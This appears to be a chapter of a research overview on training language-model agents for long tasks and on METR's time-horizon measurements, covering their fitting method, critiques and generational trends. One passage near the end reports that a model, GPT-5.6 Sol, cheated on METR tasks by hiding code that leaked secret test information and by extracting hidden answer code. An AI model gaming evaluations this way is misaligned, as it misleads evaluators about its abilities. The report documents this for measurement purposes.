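Long tasks usually demand more knowledge and harder reasoning as well as more steps, so failure on them doesn't show that length is the cause. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (accepted at the International Conference on Machine Learning 2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length by using tasks with the same decision rules and kind of reasoning but different numbers of actions. According to labindex's short note on the study, *horizon length*, most of the experiments used a model with only 1.7 billion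 weights, though the researchers also checked their results on one with 4 billion.

Increasing task length alone made training severely unstable. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an automated summary of the study, describes steady improvement on the shorter Sudoku puzzles and sudden collapse on the longer ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of finding successes and assigning credit.

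They then shortened the tasks for the agent without making the puzzles easier. One method let the agent bundle several actions into one decision, such as filling three Sudoku cells at once. Another divided the goal into subgoals that a program could check, such as completing one three-by-three block. According to the lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, these changes made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. WisPaper reports that bundling worked better when the model chose how many actions to combine than when the number was fixed. Labindex reports that training eventually collapsed when the researchers artificially lengthened the tasks again. Together, these results are good evidence that the number of decisions caused the training problems, at least in small models.

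The models trained on shortened tasks also did better on longer versions they had not trained on, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalisation. According to WisPaper, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45. It struggled when a puzzle required a solving technique absent from its training. The improvement on longer tasks gives some support to Kokotajlo's expectation that skill would transfer from short tasks to longer ones. But a puzzle with 45 empty cells requires the same kinds of decision as one with 20, while replacing a company's billing system requires new kinds of decision as the work goes on.

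Other experiments found much weaker generalisation to longer tasks. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) used imitation to train a model of the same size (1.7 billion weights) on 4-step tasks. The model then completed every 4-step task, but only 25% of 8-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Accumulating errors were only part of the reason. Even when given a correct history at each point, the model chose the right next action 69% of the time in 8-step tasks and 50% in 16-step tasks. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, models that had learned to find shortest paths coped well with new maps but consistently failed on longer problems. Whether a model generalises to longer tasks therefore depends on the task and the training method, so developers can't assume that it will.

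### Lengthening episodes gradually

If long tasks are too hard at first, a developer can start with short ones. Suppose the agent with 80% success per step practises 5-step tasks until it reaches 95% per step. It would then finish a 20-step task 36% of the time, and 97% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. *h1* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the experience needed grows exponentially with task length when a model trains only on the longest tasks, but only polynomially when the length increases in stages. In its experiments, training on chains of school mathematics problems raised accuracy on harder mathematics tests by a factor of up to 2.06.

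A high step limit can still be useful once an agent has learned the basics. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web agents to imitate their own successful attempts, with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The agents with the 20-step limit learned slowly at first and recovered only after several rounds of training. They eventually outperformed the others on complex websites that required exploration, but the limit made little difference on simpler sites.

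*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied gradual lengthening to research agents that search the web and inspect images. The model had 9 billion weights and had already been trained to imitate about 27,000 demonstrations. The agent could use tools for 25 turns during the first five rounds of RL, 50 during the next ten, and 75 during the last ten. The update rule didn't have to change. Collecting each round's 512 attempts took an average of 14.8 minutes in the first five rounds and 25.3 minutes after that, so starting with fewer turns also saved time.

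The finished agent scored 35.7% on BrowseComp-V³, a test of visual web research, when limited to 50 turns. The best similar-sized agent in the comparison scored 32.3%. It is unclear how much of this comes from gradual lengthening, because the recipe also used guidance from a stronger model and, when the agent stopped exploring, returned to an earlier version and encouraged more varied behaviour. A run with a 75-turn limit from the start did no better early on than one with 25 turns, and then got worse. The high limit may not have caused that decline, because the run kept the stronger model's guidance on throughout, and a 25-turn run with prolonged guidance also got worse.

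*KLong* (2026) extends the time limit in stages for tasks too long to fit in a model's context window. It reports large gains over other agents, but it also changes the imitation stage, so those gains don't measure the effect of extending the time limit alone.

### Judging steps instead of whole attempts

Jiang and colleagues judge steps in hindsight. A small separate model converts each step, together with its context, into a list of numbers, so that steps with similar meanings have similar numbers. The training procedure then compares steps in new attempts with steps from successful ones. Steps typical of success score higher, and those scores are combined with the usual GRPO credit:

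$$A_t = \frac{A_{\text{episode}} + \omega\, A_{\text{step},t}}{1 + \omega},$$

where $\omega$ sets the weight of the step's own score. A good search in a failed attempt can now receive more credit than the bad guess that followed it. One version uses a fixed collection of earlier successes, so it can learn even when every new attempt fails.

Across seven question-answering tests, the better version of the method at each model size raised the average score from 34.7% with GRPO to 39.2% for a model with 3 billion weights, and from 39.5% to 44.1% for one with 7 billion. The extra calculation took about 0.8% of training time. Because the method rewards resemblance to past successes, it may undervalue a good step that no successful attempt has used. Such steps may matter more on unfamiliar projects.

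Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a critic but assign credit mainly by turn. In one search agent's episodes, they found that differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions. If $V_t$ is the predicted score at the start of turn $t$, an intermediate turn changes the prediction by $\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$. Writing the test in the invoice repair, for instance, would raise it from 0.25 to 0.70, a change of +0.45. The turn's credit is

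$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where the last change compares the actual score with the critic's final prediction, and $\lambda$ reduces the influence of later turns. A smaller adjustment then distinguishes tokens within the turn without changing their average credit.

Ordinary PPO applies $\lambda$ at every token. With $\lambda = 0.99$, less than 1% of the credit would remain after passing back across a 500-token turn, but applying $\lambda$ once per turn preserves 99% of it. Ren and colleagues report that this per-turn method consistently improves on other RL methods in search, tool use and automation. It still needs a critic that can learn from the available scores, and PPO's critic failed to do this on the longest Sudoku puzzles.

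Zheng and colleagues use a form of evolution strategies, which does not require dividing credit among steps. Their method makes small random changes to all the model's weights, runs each altered model through an episode, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. It did slightly worse than the best RL method on short puzzles but better on the longest.

| Empty cells | Before training | PPO | Better GRPO run | Evolution strategies |
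|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.5% | 90.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 31.3% | 56.3% | 67.7% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 0% | 40.6% | 53.1% |

The test set for each length had only 32 puzzles, so the 12.5-point lead over GRPO on the longest ones is a difference of four puzzles. GRPO improved the model by 30 points on the longest puzzles, compared with 22 on the shortest, so greater length did not stop the model from learning. However, GRPO's training time rose from 5.4 hours to 19.

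Most of this evidence comes from small models. Tai and colleagues tested gradual lengthening at 9 billion weights, and Jiang and colleagues tested hindsight at only 3 and 7 billion. Ren and colleagues went up to 30 billion, but their larger model uses only about 3 billion for each token. Evolution strategies raised a 27-billion-weight web agent's success rate from 29.5% to 36.2%, but there was no RL run for comparison. Larger models succeed more often before training, so they may gain less from these remedies at the same task length, but they may still need the remedies for the much longer tasks that the strong claim is about.

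### Getting more feedback from the environment

An environment can also report progress before an attempt ends. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* divides an attempt at milestones and gives credit for progress within each part. In the invoice repair, a program could check whether the agent had reproduced the bug, whether the new test passed, and whether the older tests still passed. An attempt that reached two milestones would score higher than one that reached none, even though both failed. Developers can add such scores while keeping GRPO or PPO. The subgoals in Kim and colleagues' study work similarly.

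As the TravelPlanner results showed, partial credit may add little when a model already succeeds fairly often. It should help more when complete successes are very rare, as long as attempts differ in how far they get.

In their survey *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues say that as tasks get longer, training is moving towards giving credit for individual steps. They also warn that training and evaluation signals may share the same biases, in which case a flaw in the milestones could raise both training and evaluation scores without improving the work. Developers must also know what counts as progress, which is easy to specify for a Sudoku block or a failing test but much harder six months into a project whose plan has changed.

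## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

METR estimates a model's time horizon by comparing its success rate on a set of tasks with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. The horizon is expressed in human working time, so models that can manage only a few seconds of work can be placed on the same scale as models that can manage hours. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this description before criticising the measure.

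### From timed people to a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times faster on graphics chips.

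The researchers then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timings.

Next, each model attempts each task about eight times in a harness. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, an attempt must reach a threshold that represents human performance to count as a success.

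The last step is to fit a curve. If $t$ is a task's human time, the method assumes that the model's chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula is easier to use when written as odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Suppose an agent completes 90% of 10-minute tasks and 25% of 270-minute tasks. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 3 on the long ones. The long tasks take 27 times as long and the odds are 27 times lower, so $\beta = 1$. The odds fall to 1 to 1 at $9 \times 10 = 90$ minutes, which is the 50% horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is $90/4 = 22.5$ minutes.

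Real results don't lie exactly on such a curve, so METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. To get an error range, it repeats the fit on thousands of random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

METR mainly reports the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to estimate, but a 50% success rate is far too unreliable for many uses. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every range of lengths. Nearly all of them would also have to be free of faults. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

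### A constant chance of failure

The simplest explanation for the falling curve is that longer tasks have more steps at which an agent can fail. If steps are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the number an agent can finish in a row with probability $s$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing 693. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second can do tasks ten times as long. Progress on short tests can therefore slow while progress on long tasks remains rapid. But each doubling of task length requires removing half the remaining errors, and we can't tell from this arithmetic whether more post-training will keep doing that.

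Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same idea to human working time. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work a person would need, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is $2^{-t/h}$, where $h$ is its 50% horizon and acts as a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.322$ times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than two minutes.

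Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR's horizons were 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of 0.25 is close to the prediction, given the noise.

The half-life model does worse on OpenAI's GPT-5. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of $0.322 \times 137 = 44$ minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported a measured 80% horizon of only 25 minutes.

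This is evidence against a single half-life, but the 25-minute figure came from a fitted curve. METR (2026) found that until March 2026 its fitting procedure had made the curves slightly too shallow, which generally shortened 80% horizons. It also found that other reasonable curves could as much as double recent models' 80% horizons. Doubling GPT-5's would remove the discrepancy.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also explain it, as Ord noted in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 8 hours on half the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its 50% horizon over all the tasks is about 91 minutes. With a single half-life of 91 minutes, its 80% horizon would be 29 minutes, but it is actually 20 minutes, even though the failure rate never changes within any task. GPT-5's results look like a mixture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on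 tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at one task would all succeed less than 2% of the time.

Ord has since dropped the constant failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's newer conclusion that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao then proves that METR's curves can't support this conclusion either, because a curve drawn across different tasks doesn't show how the risk of failure changes within a single task.

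If each task had its own constant failure rate, the horizon for succeeding on all four attempts at a task would be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's study of METR's data, in which the four-attempt horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3. Under Zhao's model, that would mean the failure rate rises during a task. But this inference assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. In four experiments on artificial tasks with two open models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. The half-life is therefore a useful approximation for converting one horizon into another, but it is poor evidence of how agents fail.

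### Errors that compound and errors that agents repair

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar arithmetic to argue that language models could not produce long answers reliably, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A model writes one token at a time. If each token might introduce an error that the model can't recover from, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer grows. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this kind of calculation assumes that accuracy per step stays constant and that the model never corrects itself.

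Agents often correct themselves, as in the invoice repair. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 5% of its steps. If every mistake is fatal, it has a 50% chance of getting through about 14 steps. If it notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, only 1% of steps are fatal, and it has the same chance of getting through 69. If it repairs 49 out of 50, that rises to 693. Better checking and repair can therefore make the tasks an agent can finish about fifty times longer, even if it makes mistakes just as often. This calculation ignores the extra steps that repairs take.

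Kwa and colleagues found signs of such an improvement when they read failed attempts by GPT-4 and by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. In 12 of its 31 failed attempts, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1's failures came from harder tasks.

People may be even better than AI agents at recovering from mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may repair failed parts of a task more often, but also points out that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

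An agent can fix only the mistakes it detects. Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out relevant information. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger for work in which mistakes stay hidden than for work like program repair, where a test can expose them within seconds.

### Carrying out a plan that is already made

A model might fail at a long task because it plans badly or because it makes mistakes carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues isolated the second problem. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and the researchers could make it as long as they liked.

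The first experiment gave open models with 4 to 32 billion weights one word per turn and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models went considerably longer without an error than small ones, although the task required no knowledge that the small ones lacked.

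Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, contrary to the constant-rate model. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. When the record had no errors, models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, and using a larger model didn't help. A model becomes more likely to make a mistake when its earlier mistakes are in the record, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

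Reasoning before each answer removed this effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. These models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which suggests that post-training can remove one cause of failure on long tasks. But the training may not have been the only cause of the improvement, because the record left out the models' earlier reasoning, the models worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers, and deleting the history also helped models that didn't reason.

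In another experiment, the researchers put all the words into a single turn and looked for the most words a model could add with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six without reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, could add over 100.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied errors, if the rate is constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
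| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet was much smaller on METR's measure, at 138 minutes against 75. Real tasks depend on much more than careful execution, and Sinha and colleagues say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. METR wouldn't count a long sum as a long task. By its definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. A long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

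### How far the tasks resemble real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and well specified, they don't involve other people, and a program scores the result. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the suite. Messiness therefore seems to lower the horizon without slowing its growth, at least in this suite, where even the messiest tasks are fairly tidy.

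The measure also uses the time a task takes someone new to the project. METR tested agents on problems from its own code, which took contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A task that takes a contractor two hours could take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours.

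*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that METR-style time horizons are much longer than the horizons agents achieve in real work. Naam's METR-style estimates at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam reconstructed those estimates from a general index of AI capability, so the ratios reflect errors in the index as well as any real gap.

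METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Developers can turn almost any task that a program can grade into a training environment, so METR's automatically scored tasks inevitably resemble those that agents practise on. A rising horizon is therefore good evidence that post-training works on checkable software tasks, but weaker evidence that the skill is general.

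METR's main reply to the charge of narrowness is *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applied the method to benchmarks in other fields, including self-driving and computer use. The absolute horizons differed enormously and each benchmark was noisy, but together they pointed to a similar trend. The *Transformer* critic replied there that many of these benchmarks rely on guessed human times, are just as unrealistic, and are targets for which developers tune their models. The objection is serious because benchmarks that share a flaw can agree with each other and all be misleading.

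### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Measurement is weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the strong claim. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours.

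With so few long tasks, changing some of them can move a model's score considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes under the new version of the suite, although it was the same model. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

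Timing people on such tasks takes a lot of work. The original study used 2,529 hours of human labor. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, even if every attempt succeeded.

The recorded task times are noisy. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones METR has overestimated, so the best models' measured horizons are probably somewhat too long. In March 2026, METR calculated how much this and other choices would change recent models' results.

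| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Another reasonable success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Correcting for noise in human times | About 30% lower, possibly 0–60% | About 20% higher, possibly 0–50% |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Little change |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Lower for most recent models |

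The choice of curve can shorten a model's measured 50% horizon when the model improves. METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Fitting a logistic curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails at very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve and push its 50% point out to longer tasks. Removing them makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon and lengthens the 80% one.

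Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard the 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon could rise quickly between 2 and 30 minutes without the model improving unusually fast.

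### Robust growth, uncertain lengths

METR uses only people's successful attempts to set a task's length. In the original study, about half of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks failed. METR leaves out failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone works for six hours without finishing, that is usually some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours.

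*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data to include failed attempts and the uncertainty in human times. Counting the failures raised models' horizons by 28–47%, and including the uncertainty widened their confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the best horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

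The doubling time is more robust because it depends on ratios. If every human time were double the true value, every model's horizon would be doubled too, and the growth from one model to the next would not change. Only an error that varies with task length can alter the rate. Suppose the human times are right for one-minute tasks, but tasks measured at 16 hours really take 8. Growth from one minute to the 16-hour tasks would then be 8.9 doublings instead of 9.9, so the true doubling time would be about 11% longer than the measured one.

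The same error matters far more over a short period. If two-hour tasks are timed correctly but tasks listed as 16 hours really take 8, apparent growth from 2 to 16 hours is two doublings rather than three, and the true doubling time is 50% longer than it appears. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because the times for most of the longest tasks are estimates. The long-run trend is therefore better established than any recent change in its speed.

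Another criticism is that METR holds models to a fixed success rate that people don't reach on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead looks for the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. By that measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by the ordinary measure over the same period. But if many people failed for irrelevant reasons, as METR believes, the human standard is too low and the new measure overstates the models' horizons.

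ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to its harder tasks. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an average professional would need, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

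## What successive model generations have achieved

METR's measurements begin with GPT-2, a 2019 language model with a horizon of about two seconds, meaning it could finish software tasks that take a programmer about that long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4. By November 2026, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

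### Horizons by generation

METR has used three sets of tasks: the original 170 (version 1.0), the 228 in Time Horizon 1.1, and the new, harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026. The table shows 50% horizons, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where available.

| Model | Release | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | – |
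| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min (44–144) | 101 min (58–170) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) | – |
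| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | About 6 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours (5.3–66) | – |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | – | – | Up to 27 hours |

The same model can have different horizons on different task sets, so progress can be measured only by comparing figures in the same column. An increase from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November would imply a doubling time of about eight months, but Kinniment and colleagues estimate 3.6 months. The difference is likely because the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks that take humans equally long. The best models of November would therefore probably have scored well above 27 hours on version 1.1 if it had contained enough long tasks to measure them.

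Even the version 1.1 column isn't fully consistent. METR published most of the column's figures in January 2026, before correcting an error in its curve fitting that March, but the Opus 4.6 figure comes from after the correction. The correction lowered that model's estimated time horizon by roughly a sixth, from about 14.5 hours.

The confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap heavily, but they mostly reflect how much the results could change with a different set of tasks. Since the models attempted largely the same tasks, an unusually easy set would have raised all their scores together. The overlap therefore doesn't mean that the models might be equally capable, and their order is more certain than the size of the gaps between them.

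METR did not measure every important release in 2026, and by August it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating attempts. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such attempts as successes would credit the model for work it avoided, but counting them as failures might hide an ability to do the work honestly.

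METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic, rather than on a time horizon. Anthropic also had the chance to edit METR's summary. This is weaker evidence than results on a large set of tasks, but it points in the same direction.

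In coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on the new tasks. However, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The 27-hour figure is therefore stronger evidence that models can now handle tasks longer than a working day than it is of those tasks' exact length.

### How fast horizons have doubled

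METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on both the period and the task set.

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Version 1.0 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
| 2023–2025 | Version 1.0 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| 2023–2025 | Version 1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024–2025 | Version 1.0 | 109 days | 10-fold |
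| 2024–2025 | Version 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 report | New tasks | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The usual long-run estimate of the doubling time is about seven months. METR again got 196 days when it combined the newer models' version 1.1 scores with the old scores of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it did not retest. The November report's doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than the 89 days for 2024–2025, but the two figures are based on different tasks and models, so the difference doesn't show that progress slowed.

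Changing the tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, often because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or a task was easy to cheat on. These changes lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, horizons grew 26-fold on version 1.0 and 61-fold on version 1.1, which shortens the doubling time between the two models from 188 days to 148.

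The change in tasks explains more of the apparent acceleration when the recent period starts in 2023 than when it starts in 2024. On version 1.0, horizons doubled 1.9 times a year over 2019–2025. From 2023, they doubled 2.2 times a year on version 1.0 and 2.8 times on version 1.1, so only about a third of the increase from 1.9 to 2.8 appears without changing the tasks. From 2024, the rates were 3.4 on version 1.0 and 4.1 on version 1.1, so about two-thirds of the increase from 1.9 to 4.1 appears without the change. These shares are approximate because METR tested fewer models on version 1.1. METR also considers the new suite better overall. If it is, the faster rate may partly correct an earlier underestimate.

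METR also changed the software that runs its tests, but this had a smaller effect overall. On the original tasks, the new software lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. But METR found little difference when it ran three models on the new suite with both the old and new software.

Saturation matters most for estimates of very recent growth. When a model solves nearly all the hardest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its ability ends. In the first months of 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 hours or 20. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. An 8-hour estimate would therefore imply an ordinary doubling time of 4.3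 months between the two models, while a 20-hour estimate would imply an unusually fast 1.3 months.

Some of the acceleration could also come from the time-horizon scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes in METR's suite differ little in difficulty for AI. Models passed through this range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1, which reached about 40 minutes in December 2024.

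Starting with models whose time horizons exceed 30 minutes reduces this problem. Horizons doubled every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. Starting from o3 instead gives a doubling time of 5.2 months. Comparisons of two models are noisy, but both doubling times are shorter than the long-run trend's, so the easy range can't explain all of the acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

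Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability, including METR's time horizon. These measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems without external tools, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Progress has therefore probably accelerated on work with checkable answers, though by an uncertain amount, and there is much less evidence of acceleration on other work.

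### Other programming tests

Other tests can show whether the gains depend on METR's particular tasks. The *Coding Agent Index* from the testing company Artificial Analysis scores a model together with a harness, usually the one its developer provides. The company's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 67, two points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 also scored about 67, and Fable 5.1 scored 70. These gains of a few points aren't comparable to a doubling of the time horizon, because a small increase in the success rate can allow an agent to finish much longer tasks, as the earlier arithmetic on errors showed.

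GPT-6 Astra also used a third as many tokens as its predecessor on the coding index. Using fewer tokens for the same work leaves an agent more of its context window and budget for longer jobs. On Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, however, both models scored 61, so a single score can miss a gain in efficiency.

Code may pass automatic tests even though a project's maintainers wouldn't want it. In the invoice example, an agent could pass the tests by writing a special rule for one particular 29 February, but the bug would return four years later. METR found that maintainers would not merge many of the changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark.

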